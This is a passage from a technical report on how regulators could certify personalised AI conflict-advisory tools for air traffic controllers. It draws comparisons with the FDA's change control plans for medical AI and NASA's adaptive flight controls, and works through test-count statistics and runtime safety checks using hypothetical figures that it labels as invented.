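4. **Construct critical scenarios.** One controller has turned an aircraft to pass behind another and then hands over the sector. The next controller's profile advises a climb, and the controller, now busy with the climb, forgets to turn the first aircraft back.
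5. **Assess each performance area.** A simulation could estimate how often the forgotten turn leads to a new conflict, while lawyers consider who would be responsible.
6. **Evaluate the combined results.** The developers either change the design or refine its requirements and move to the next stage.
7. **Improve the data or methods.** If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, the developers gather better evidence and repeat step five.

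The cycle suits personalised tools because it covers the whole control room. Testing each profile alone would not reveal the handover problem, since both profiles gave safe advice.

The framework rates performance in each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) explain in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that developers may accept a tolerable result in one area in exchange for a benefit in another. An assessor would need to make sure that nobody used better efficiency to excuse one controller's weaker safety results.

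#### A toolbox without learning assurance

HUCAN's toolbox contains 15 methods, each labelled with the performance areas and stages of development it suits. One is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic search for ways each part of an operation could depart from its intended behaviour. Agent-based simulation models how people and machines affect one another, and can start early in development. Simulations with real controllers come later, when the design is ready for them to try.

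None of the 15 methods addresses learning assurance, the evidence behind a trained model. Lanzi and colleagues explain that HUCAN concentrated on other areas because EASA and others had recently produced many methods for it. They also found no direct counterpart to learning assurance in SESAR's process for research projects.

This division of work was reasonable for a small project, but for a personalised tool it does not address how many decisions a profile needs or whether the profile reflects a habit or a coincidence. Developers using HUCAN's framework would still have EASA's objectives to meet, but would have to find the methods elsewhere.

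#### What the experts thought

Representatives of other SESAR projects that use AI helped shape HUCAN's work in two workshops. A second group, including EASA, developers and researchers, then reviewed the results. The reviewers found the approach sound and useful, and liked that it added certification to the performance areas aviation projects already assess. However, developers and the organisations that would use the tools found the process difficult to apply. They asked for practical instructions and a toolbox closer to industry's existing methods.

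CORDIS's *Holistic Unified Certification Approach for Novel systems based on advanced automation* reports that the researchers also tried the framework and its guidelines on the project's case studies. Favourable reviews show that experts consider the framework sensible, but a stronger test would measure whether it helps teams find more faults. Researchers could plant known problems in a design and compare how many are found by teams with and without the framework.

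#### Whether HUCAN studied an adaptive tool

HUCAN's case studies do not appear to include a tool that learns in service or adapts to individual controllers. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, describe four cases about the dynamic use of airspace, which managers can reshape as traffic changes. The paper discusses the risks of systems that switch between full automation and working with a person. This switching is closer to CODA's changes of mode than to a personal profile.

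Stroeve's team worked through another case in detail, an assistant that helps controllers sequence aircraft. They state that the framework excludes adaptive and generative AI.

HUCAN's researchers knew about the problem they left out. An earlier project report, *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024), listed learning from new data and "tailored solutions" among the features of AI-based automation. Lanzi and colleagues also noted that profiling users could help to tune an assistant but would raise ethical questions. ATC Network's report on the project's final event, *HUCAN proposes new approach to certifying AI in air traffic management*, gives AI's "learning and adaptive nature" as a reason certification is difficult.

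A frozen profile for each controller arguably falls within the framework's scope, because the profile does not change during use. Developers could test this by taking one personalised tool through the seven steps. The 2024 paper already recommends tailoring certification to each location where a system operates. If each controller also needed a tailored assessment, the work would multiply, so developers would have to establish which steps they could complete once for all controllers.

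### SafeTeam's reviews by aviation authorities

SafeTeam's reviewers assessed actual prototypes. The project's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025) reports that the UK Civil Aviation Authority examined an assistant for en-route controllers and another that warns pilots of an unstable approach to landing. Spain's aviation safety agency, AESA, examined an assistant that estimates the risk of a drone colliding with other aircraft. The reviews ran alongside development, and the developers adopted some of the recommendations.

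The reviewers thought it was too early to take a regulatory position and recommended a formal review closer to live trials, when the products would be more mature. Their comments are useful advice about what an authority may ask for, but they are not a trial decision.

#### The controllers' assistant

The British reviewers found no way to detect whether the assistant's forecasts were becoming less reliable over time. The assistant also appeared not to show how uncertain its forecasts were, which would make it harder for controllers to know when to trust them. The reviewers wanted the developers to monitor for over-reliance, protect the system against cyberattacks, and settle who would be responsible if its advice contributed to an incident. They also encouraged continuous monitoring of safety indicators such as sector overload, the time taken to resolve conflicts and the number of controller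 interventions.

The aviation experts also noted that the assistant made no allowance for regional procedures, such as those in the London and Scottish airspace regions, or for a controller's experience. They saw this as a possible barrier to its adoption, but did not ask for a separate model for each controller. A simple setting for newly qualified controllers might meet the concern.

The reviewers' advice on over-reliance needs more work. They suggest studying it with models such as the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate their own workload. A controller who accepts everything the software proposes may report a low workload, so the questionnaire could fail to detect over-reliance. Inserting inferior advisories into simulator sessions, as suggested earlier, would measure it more directly.

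The reviewers note that no dedicated approval route exists for an advisory-only forecasting tool and suggest that certification matters more once a tool goes beyond advice. They expect the air traffic service provider to validate and approve the assistant through its own safety management system. In the EU, a conflict-advisory tool would almost certainly also need a certificate from EASA.

Personalisation would make responsibility harder to assign. If a profile copied a controller's habit of turning aircraft late, its manufacturer could argue that the fault came from the controller. The controller could reply that the manufacturer had chosen which decisions to copy and had presented the result as advice.

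#### Lessons from the other two assistants

The pilots' assistant used flight data only from the Airbus A320 family and from certain airlines and airports. The reviewers asked for tests under a wider range of conditions. Pilots in focus groups had also said that they usually recognise an unstable approach and know how to correct it, so they might not need the warning. Controllers might likewise see no need for a profile that advises exactly what they were about to do.

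The drone assistant marks areas with too little surveillance data as "unknown risk", but AESA worried that users might mistake missing data for low risk. A personalised conflict tool has the same problem when a controller has rarely handled a particular type of crossing. If the tool falls back on the group profile, as suggested earlier, it would need a prominent label such as "outside your recorded experience", because the line on the radar display looks the same whether it is based on the controller's own record or the group's.

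### One conflict, two different advisories

Suppose two controllers face the same right-angle crossing. One controller's profile advises turning the later aircraft behind the other, and the second's advises a climb.

Bluebird's instructors would examine how well each solution worked as part of a whole traffic plan. They could give both full marks, because the course teaches trainees to use a variety of techniques. The difference between the profiles would matter to them only if one solution was worse. HUCAN's assessors would look for situations where the difference itself caused trouble, such as a handover or a supervisor trying to predict how much traffic the sector could take. SafeTeam's reviewers would probably ask whether the difference reflected experience or regional procedures, how certain each profile was, and who would be responsible if the advice was wrong.

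An assessor would still need to know whether the two profiles differ because the controllers do, since profiles trained on little data could disagree by chance. Engineers could test this by splitting each controller's recorded decisions into two random halves and training a separate profile on each half. Suppose profiles from different controllers disagree in 20 of 100 test conflicts, while two profiles from the same controller disagree in 18. Most of the apparent personalisation would then be noise, and the provider would have little reason to approve separate profiles, however well each one performed in an exam.

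## Updates approved in advance in medicine, and adaptive flight control

An authority could avoid assessing every retrained profile from scratch by agreeing in advance which changes are allowed and how to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already does this for medical AI. NASA tried flight controls that kept learning while a pilot was flying, which is harder.

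### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer instead describes future changes when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed this approach for AI in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

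FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand. If an update fails them, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it.
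- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA's current guidance, the August 2025 edition, keeps this structure. FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. The FDA authorises each plan with a particular version of the device. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to apply again and re-establish the plan for the new version.

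In its 2024 text, the FDA wants manufacturers to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version. This would help catch the gradual decline over many small updates described earlier. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will stop developers from learning too much about a test set they use repeatedly.

Two of the FDA's hypothetical examples show how closely a manufacturer has to follow its plan. In one, software recommends ventilator settings, and the plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The manufacturer may release the update at those sites if it follows the protocol. If it has to use a different reference standard (the way of establishing the right answer), it will need a new submission. In the other, software that spots misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays is updated to spot collapsed lungs too. The plan does not cover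 this new function, however accurate it is.

### Local and automatic changes

The FDA accepts that an update may differ between hospitals or between patients. The manufacturer must state which local conditions justify the difference, how often updates will occur and how it will tell users which version they have.

In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) argue that discussions of adaptive medical AI have focused on change over time and underestimated differences between copies. If each copy learns from its own site or patient, regulators may have to monitor every copy, and the chance that at least one goes badly wrong rises with the number of copies. Suppose a control centre has 20 controllers and updates each controller's profile twice a year. If each update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious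 fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰).

Hatherley and Sparrow suggest that hospitals could sometimes avoid these differences through federated learning, in which many sites train one shared model without pooling their raw data. For controllers, that would improve the group model but would not produce personal ones. Hatherley and Sparrow also expect some doctors to try to steer a system by choosing what data to enter. A controller could do the same by rejecting good advisories to shift the profile towards a style they prefer.

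For automatic updates, the FDA suggests limiting how far the software may change, and it advises manufacturers to discuss such plans with it early. It considers the device's benefits and risks, the proposed change and its own experience with similar plans. The FDA is therefore more open to learning in service than EASA, whose proposed rules exclude such learning, but the FDA has not promised to authorise it.

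### One device updated under its plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. In 2024, the FDA authorised version 1 and a plan for changing it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the manufacturer, IMVARIA, developed version 2 under that plan.

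Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air the patient can forcefully breathe out). If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, whose data the developers had not used for training. Version 2 had to meet the original targets of more than 30 per cent sensitivity (the share of IPF cases it finds) and more than 80 per cent specificity (the share of other patients it correctly clears). The results also had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in either measure.

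| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. If neither version were more accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The paper's significance test (*p* = 1.00) compares how many patients each version flagged as having IPF. Both flagged 63, so the test cannot show which version was more accurate.

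An assessor of controllers' profiles could copy the paired comparison, which needs far fewer cases than two separate trials. The 10-point margin calls for more caution, because a 10-point fall among the 83 patients with IPF would mean about eight more missed diagnoses. The researchers also reused the patients from version 1's main study, and they acknowledge that this is not a new independent validation. A pass would be weaker evidence after several updates had been tested on the same patients.

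### How many plans exist, and whether devices learn in use

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 (5.4 per cent) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of those plans, 72 per cent disclosed all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be notified.

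*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices had plans. If both counts were right and covered the same devices, the other 626 devices would have had only 15 plans. The researchers more likely used different methods to select devices or identify plans.

Neither count shows how many plans allow automatic updates. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI after approval, states that devices on the market are generally locked, and that changes require controlled validation even when a plan covers them. Fibresolve fits this description, because the manufacturer built and tested version 2 before release. Experts told MedTech Dive that plans could lead to more automated updates, which suggests that such updates are mostly still to come.

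The FDA is considering a different approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it raised the possibility of evaluating them similarly to how doctors gain their credentials, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The first idea resembles Bluebird's exam for AI agents. The second would be harder to adopt in air traffic control, where serious events are too rare for monitoring to reveal a dangerous profile quickly.

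The EU may introduce similar plans for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that these would cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and foreseeing them is often impossible for innovative AI. Routine retraining of a controller's profile is easier to foresee, and Europe's proposed "anticipated minor change" for control-room equipment could serve a similar purpose.

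### A change plan for a controller's profile

A plan for a personalised conflict tool might look like this in outline. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | New parameters trained on the same controller's decisions in the same sector, up to twice a year. No new inputs or types of advisory |
| Fixed test set | A large set of simulated conflicts that every profile must solve safely, plus decisions by the controller that engineers keep out of training |
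| Acceptance thresholds | No unsafe advisory in any test conflict. Agreement with the controller no more than 10 points below that of the original or current profile |
| Return to the previous version | The last approved profile stays available, with the group profile as a second fallback |
| Notice to the user | Examples of changed advice before the first shift with the new profile, and the option to keep the old one |

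Under this plan, teaching the tool to advise level changes would require a new approval, as would teaching the feeding-tube software to detect collapsed lungs. The plan would also have to define the reference standard, so that engineers could not judge one update against the controller's decisions and the next against an instructor's opinion just because the profile scored better that way.

The safety tests can stay fixed, apart from additions, but the set of the controller's own decisions needs renewing because habits change. Renewing it makes scores hard to compare. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for a model's improvement on current data, the effect of changes in the data, and how much earlier knowledge the model retains. A simplified example shows why separate measures help. The figures are the share of conflicts in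 which a profile agrees with its controller.

| Profile | Last year's test conflicts | This year's test conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 92% | 85% |
| Retrained | 84% | 90% |

The old profile's agreement with the controller was 92 per cent on last year's conflicts and 85 per cent on this year's. Retraining raised agreement on this year's conflicts to 90 per cent but lowered it on last year's to 84 per cent. Comparing only the old profile's score last year with the new profile's score this year would show a 2-point decline and hide both effects of retraining. The lower agreement on last year's conflicts is acceptable if the controller has deliberately changed technique, but not if the profile has lost what it learned about summer traffic. In Burgon's simulations, models learned and retained knowledge steadily when the patient population changed gradually, but rapid changes forced a trade-off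 between learning and retention.

A paired test of agreement need not be very large. Suppose the old and new profiles agree with the controller equally often over *n* conflicts, and exactly one of them agrees in a share *q* of those conflicts. The test can then rule out, with roughly 95 per cent confidence, a fall in agreement larger than

1.645 × √(*q*/*n*)

When *q* is 10 per cent and there are 100 conflicts, the result is 5.2 percentage points. The new profile would therefore pass if the margin were 10 points but fail if it were 5.

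Returning to the old profile is not automatically safe, because the sector's routes may have changed since engineers tested it. The provider would have to retest stored profiles whenever the airspace changed. It would normally switch profiles between shifts so that the advice did not change halfway through a conflict.

### Where the comparison with medicine fails

If Fibresolve misreads one patient's scan, the next patient's scan stays the same. Controllers, however, share traffic, so a change to one controller's profile can affect others. If a new profile leads a controller to turn aircraft later, the neighbouring sector and the colleague who takes over both receive different traffic. With 20 controllers, there are 380 possible handovers from one person to another, and updating one profile affects 38 of them. A change plan would therefore need to include tests of handovers and neighbouring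 sectors as well as a separate test for each profile.

Medicine also has better reference answers than air traffic control. A panel of specialists settled the diagnoses in the Fibresolve study, with surgical tissue available for 94.7 per cent of patients. No laboratory test can establish whether a controller should have told an aircraft to turn or to climb.

A personal profile also differs from a medical device in that it adapts to the controller who is supposed to catch its mistakes. A medical device may adapt to a hospital or patient, but a doctor with separate training still interprets the result. The FDA asks manufacturers whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors. When a profile is trained to imitate its user, the user is the reference standard and the profile is likely to make the same errors, so the provider needs another source of judgement,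 such as an instructor.

### NASA's flights with learning controls

A change plan leaves time to test an update before anyone uses it. NASA, however, wanted flight controls that could adapt within seconds, so that a pilot could keep flying after damage or a jammed control surface.

Adaptive flight control had already failed in 1967, on one of the X-15 rocket planes. The plane's control system adjusted its own gain, or how strongly it responded to errors. The plane went into a spin on its way back from high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but an oscillation prevented the system from reducing its gain. The plane broke up and Adams died.

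NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project later tested neural networks on the NF-15B, a modified F-15 fighter. In 1999 the team flew networks that engineers had trained on the ground. In a later series of tests, another network learned during flight, but the team recorded its output without letting it affect the controls. EASA's idea of shadow operations is similar.

The second generation of the system, flown in the mid-2000s, used what it learned. It converted the pilot's stick movements into the response that a healthy aircraft should give. A conventional controller then calculated how to move the control surfaces, and neural networks added a correction. Each network multiplied measured flight quantities, and combinations of them, by adjustable weights. In simplified form, the weight *w* on a quantity *x* changed at the rate

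−γ(*e* × *x* + λ × |*e*| × *w*)

Here *e* is the actual response minus the intended one, and γ sets the learning speed. The second term, with strength λ, pulls each weight back towards zero to keep it from growing without limit.

The team relied on separate safeguards, not this equation, for safety. The learning software ran on a separate research computer, while the main flight computers kept the F-15's conventional controls. A limiter kept the networks' correction within a slowly shifting window. If the correction stayed at the edge of the window for too long or reached a fixed outer limit, the research system disengaged and the conventional controls took over. The pilot could also switch off the research system.

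In 2007, NASA engineers John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported mixed results from tests in which the software froze one of the horizontal tail surfaces to imitate a jam, and pilots tried to hold formation with another aircraft. With learning on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch, but it also tended to oscillate in roll, with the pilot's corrections adding to the movement they were meant to stop. This is a general risk when a person and a machine adapt to each other. A conflict tool would change much more slowly, but the controller's habits would still be shifting while the tool learned them.

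In 2010 and 2011, NASA compared simpler adaptive controllers on an F/A-18. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll. The researchers wanted to know how much complexity was worthwhile, since a system with few changing parameters is easier to analyse.

### Why certification did not follow

In 2008, NASA's Stephen Jacklin described the obstacles to certifying flight controls that learn. Engineers had no agreed certification process, no adequate methods to show that the learning would remain stable and work quickly enough, and no agreed measures of how well an adaptive controller should perform in abnormal conditions.

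Testing is particularly difficult because the system's behaviour depends on its history. The same stick movement at the same speed and height can produce a different response after ten minutes of learning. Engineers therefore have to test sequences of events, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

The NF-15B's safeguards would also have offered less protection in a real emergency. Its failures were simulated, so disengaging the research system returned the pilot to an undamaged aircraft with controls designed for it. After real damage, the conventional controls might not cope, which is why NASA wanted adaptive ones. Disengaging a conflict tool is safer because a controller can work without its advice, provided the controller has kept up that skill and the tool does not disengage at the busiest moment.

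### Adaptation within tested limits

NASA has since used a much narrower form of adaptation on its Moon rocket, the Space Launch System. A fixed controller steers the rocket, and the adaptive part multiplies the strength of the controller's response by a single number. This number can range only from about a half to two, and it returns towards one when no adjustment is needed. NASA tested the method on the F/A-18 in 2013, and the rocket flew with it on the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022. NASA was approving the method for its own rocket, not certifying an airliner, but the flight shows that tightly limited in-flight adaptation can be used outside experiments.

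The adjustable separation margin described earlier could work the same way. The software might move the margin by no more than 0.1 NM per shift and return it to a tested default if its input data became unreliable. EASA's proposed ban on online learning would still be an obstacle in Europe.

The standards body ASTM International has turned reversion into a general method in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 for drones. Under this method, a monitor watches a complex function and hands control to a simpler, trusted one before the aircraft leaves safe limits. A developer can then use a function too complex to verify fully, but must still show that the monitor acts early enough and that the simpler function can take over from any state in which it might receive control.

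An AI system can be updated often without learning in flight. In 2022 and 2023, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA let AI agents fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, making the changes on the ground. A control centre could likewise update a profile between shifts if it had automated the tests and agreed the limits with its authority in advance.

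## A worked example with one advisory tool and forty controllers

A hypothetical control centre with forty controllers wants approval for a conflict-advisory tool that has a frozen model for each controller. Each controller works 200 shifts a year and sees ten advisories a shift, which makes 2,000 advisories a year per controller and 80,000 for the centre. Engineers plan to retrain every model twice a year.

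The assessor counts an advisory as unsafe if following it, and doing nothing else, would take two aircraft below the separation minimum. No more than one in 1,000 of any model's advisories may be unsafe. This limit is lenient, since it would let 80 unsafe advisories a year reach the screens. These figures are invented, as are the later ones about the centre, its staff and its tool.

### How many clean tests the models need

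Suppose engineers run one model on *n* simulated conflicts and find no unsafe advisory. If the true rate of unsafe advice is *p*, and the tests are independent and representative of real traffic, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean tests.

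Testing each of the forty models 3,000 times would not be enough if the assessor wants to rely on all forty bounds together. A model just over the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If all forty were just over it, the chance that at least one would pass is 87 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent by forty, leaving 0.125 per cent for each model. The chance of at least one wrong bound cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5 per cent. Each model then needs ln(800)/0.001, or about 6,700, clean tests, and the centre needs 268,000.

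Sharing 3,000 tests among the forty models would be much cheaper, but would only limit their average, which can hide one bad model.

Recorded human decisions could not supply such numbers. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* mentions over 570 scenarios from two controllers, which seems to mean about 285 each, although Guleria's thesis gives 612 for one and 571 for the other. A clean run of 285 gives a bound of about 1 in 95, and one of 600 gives 1 in 200. At MAHALO's pace of 36 conflicts in three hours, each controller would need 558 hours to get through 6,700 conflicts.

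Separation tests need no controller, so a single computer running one test a second could finish all 268,000 in just over three days. Human decisions are necessary for two other measurements:

- **Whether the advice matches the controller.** With 100 decisions kept out of training, engineers can measure an agreement rate of 85 per cent to within about 7 percentage points. Recording them takes each controller more than eight hours.
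- **Whether the controller catches bad advice.** To show that a controller notices at least nine in ten unsafe advisories, an assessor has to plant 29 of them in simulator sessions and see no misses. If one advisory in twenty is a planted one, this takes 580 advisories and about 48 hours.

Planting bad advisories more often would save time but make controllers warier than they are at work. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) describes the same problem in trials of software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. Fewer than 1 per cent of screened patients have cancer, but the trials include a much higher proportion so that they can be shorter, and this may change how the people reading the X-rays behave.

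### When a clean run proves less

The 3/*n* rule fails if the tests resemble each other too closely. Suppose the 3,000 conflicts consist of 100 crossings, each with thirty slightly different timings. If a model handles all thirty versions of a crossing alike, engineers have run only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3 per cent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. Software whose failure rate is too high can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests.

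As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out, a test run with no failures can also come from a faulty test oracle, the program that decides whether each test has passed. If the oracle and the advisory tool use the same wrong wind forecast, the oracle will pass advice that is unsafe in the real wind. An assessor could check the oracle by testing some models known to be unsafe and seeing whether it fails them.

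After a failure, engineers would naturally fix the fault and start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it can be more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. With one failure on record, a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,740 tests in total. If the failure came at test 500, the engineers would need 4,240 more, compared with 3,000 if they started again. If it came at test 2,500, they would need only 2,240 more, so starting again would be stricter. An assessor could require whichever method leaves more tests to run.

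### What retraining does to the evidence

Retraining produces a new model, and the old model's clean run does not count as evidence for it. With two updates a year, the centre has 80 versions to test annually. For all 80 bounds to hold jointly with 95 per cent confidence, each version needs about 7,400 clean tests. For the 800 versions produced over ten years, each needs about 9,700. The number of tests per version rises slowly enough that simulated testing remains practical.

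Service experience never builds up in the same way. Each model gives about 1,000 advisories before it is replaced, so even a perfect record supports an upper bound on the error rate no tighter than 3 in 1,000. The more often engineers update the models, the more the approval depends on simulation. A plan for permitted updates, like those for medical devices, would settle the procedure for approving updates but would not add service evidence.

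Collecting fresh human decisions is a bigger problem. Recording 100 per controller for each update would take 667 hours of simulator time a year across the centre. If the tool instead withheld its advisory in one suitable conflict in ten, as suggested earlier, normal work would provide about 100 unaided decisions per controller every six months. That is enough to test how well a model matches its controller, but it leaves no decisions for training the model.

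### Four designs compared

The centre could reduce this work by personalising a different part of the tool. The table gives the number of clean simulated tests needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 on every profile, with 95 per cent confidence that all the bounds hold.

| Design | Clean tests | When a new controller joins |
|---|---|---|
| Forty individual models | 268,000 | Train and test a new model |
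| Five group styles | 23,000 | Assign the controller to a tested style |
| One model that takes the profile as an input | 268,000 for forty profiles | Test the new profile, unless it lies in a range already tested |
| Personal ranking of options that have passed a common check | 3,000 | Fit a new ranking |

**Individual models** can fit each controller most closely, and a fault that arises in training one affects only that controller. But each model needs its own data, tests and records, and a model that passes may still be a poor match if its controller is inconsistent.

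**Group styles** need far less data from each controller. If eight controllers share a style and each supplies 100 decisions, engineers have 800 to train on. Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers can be grouped by how they make decisions. The survey suggests finding the styles in recorded live traffic and classifying each controller by behaviour, which would save simulator time. It also warns that a group may contain conflicting strategies. If half its members turn an aircraft 15 degrees left and half turn it 15 degrees right, a model that predicts the average will advise flying straight on. If a controller's habits change, though, the centre can move that person to another tested style without releasing new software.

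**One model with a profile input** replaces forty sets of parameters with one. A profile might consist of five settings, such as the preferred separation margin and how early to act. Testing with random profiles would limit only the average across profiles, as before. If each setting has ten values, there are 100,000 combinations, and testing each one 3,000 times takes 300 million tests. A thousand computers could finish them in three and a half days, but the bounds would still not hold jointly, and the model might behave differently between the tested values. Retraining the shared model would also invalidate the evidence for all forty controllers.

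**Personal ranking** keeps safety checks separate from controllers' preferences. A shared program generates perhaps ten possible manoeuvres. A common runtime check removes any that break fixed rules, and the controller's profile only ranks the rest. The tool shows the top-ranked manoeuvre as its advisory.

### Why every profile inherits the check's guarantee

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the general approach, in which engineers design a safety filter separately from the component whose output it filters. For a ranking tool, there is a short proof that the filter's guarantee covers every profile.

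Let *L*(*x*) be the list of options that pass the check in traffic situation *x*. Suppose the check guarantees that every option on this list meets a requirement *R*, for example that the predicted separation is at least 5 NM. Profile *i* chooses its advisory *a*ᵢ(*x*) from *L*(*x*), so *a*ᵢ(*x*) also meets *R*. This argument assumes only that the profile chooses from the list, so it holds for all forty profiles, every retrained version and even a corrupted profile that chooses from the list at random. If the list is empty, the tool shows no advisory and so cannot break *R*.

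Engineers have to make sure that the profile can only choose from the list. It should return only a position on the list, and the tool should then display the option stored there. The profile must not be able to change the options or the data the check uses. The tool must also repeat the check when the controller presses the button, because an aircraft at 450 knots covers 2.5 NM in 20 seconds.

An average error rate across options may not hold for the advice a particular profile gives. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the options that pass is unsafe. With ten options per list, up to 1 list in 100 could contain an unsafe option, and a profile that favoured that option would give unsafe advice at up to ten times the average rate.

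Engineers should therefore count lists instead of options, and fail a test if any option on its list is unsafe. A profile can give unsafe advice only when the list contains an unsafe option. If 3,000 test lists contain no unsafe options, the rate of unsafe advice is therefore bounded at 1 in 1,000 for every profile, including future ones, without a Bonferroni correction. The bound still depends on representative traffic. A controller who acts late will face tighter situations than a colleague, so the test set has to include those situations.

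### What the check does not cover

The proof concerns predicted separation, and the prediction may be wrong. Suppose the errors in the predicted closest distance follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 NM. One profile ranks a turn with a predicted 5.2 NM first, while another ranks a turn with a predicted 8 NM first. Both turns pass the check. If nobody intervenes, the actual distance will fall below 5 NM in 42 per cent of cases for the narrow turn and 0.1 per cent for the wide one. Personal preferences therefore affect safety even though the same check applies to everyone. Requiring a predicted 8 NM would hold the risk to about 0.1 per cent for all profiles, but it would lengthen detours and leave less room for personalisation.

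Wrong or missing data can also defeat the check. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) explains that a runtime monitor needs trusted inputs and a higher level of assurance than the function it monitors. Problems can arise when the monitor and the function share the software that prepares their data, or when they receive data at slightly different times. If a shared program drops an aircraft from the traffic list, the tool may advise a turn towards that aircraft and the check will pass the advice.

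An option can also be safe now and cause trouble later. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), work on runtime filters has mainly addressed immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether a command leaves a vehicle able to complete its task. In air traffic control, a turn could solve one conflict but leave the aircraft beside a storm, with no good way to avoid the next conflict. Engineers could add a rule that every aircraft must still have at least one safe manoeuvre available afterwards. The check still would not detect advice that arrives too late to be useful, or a controller who has stopped questioning the advice.

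### Errors the tool and controller share

The chance that a controller follows unsafe advice is

P(unsafe advisory) × P(controller misses it | unsafe advisory)

At the assessor's limit, the centre's screens show 80 unsafe advisories a year. If controllers miss 5 per cent of them, they follow four.

Suppose that half the unsafe advisories copy a habit of the controller, such as turning aircraft too late in a strong tailwind. The controller misses 60 per cent of these, because they look normal, and 5 per cent of the rest. The overall chance of a miss is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 32.5 per cent, so controllers follow 26 of the 80 unsafe advisories each year. A tool without personalisation could be the better choice even if it gave twice as many unsafe advisories. If its errors were unrelated to the controllers' habits, they would miss 5 per cent of 160, or eight a year.

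*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from laboratory safety in which a person detects 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant detects 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, only 6 per cent of hazards go undetected by both. But if the assistant misses every hazard that the person misses, that figure is 20 per cent and the assistant adds no protection.

An assessor should not assume independence just because one reviewer is human. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that independence has to be measured for each human-machine pairing, and that a badly organised review can easily destroy it. A personalised tool makes independence less likely from the start, because engineers train it to agree with its reviewer.

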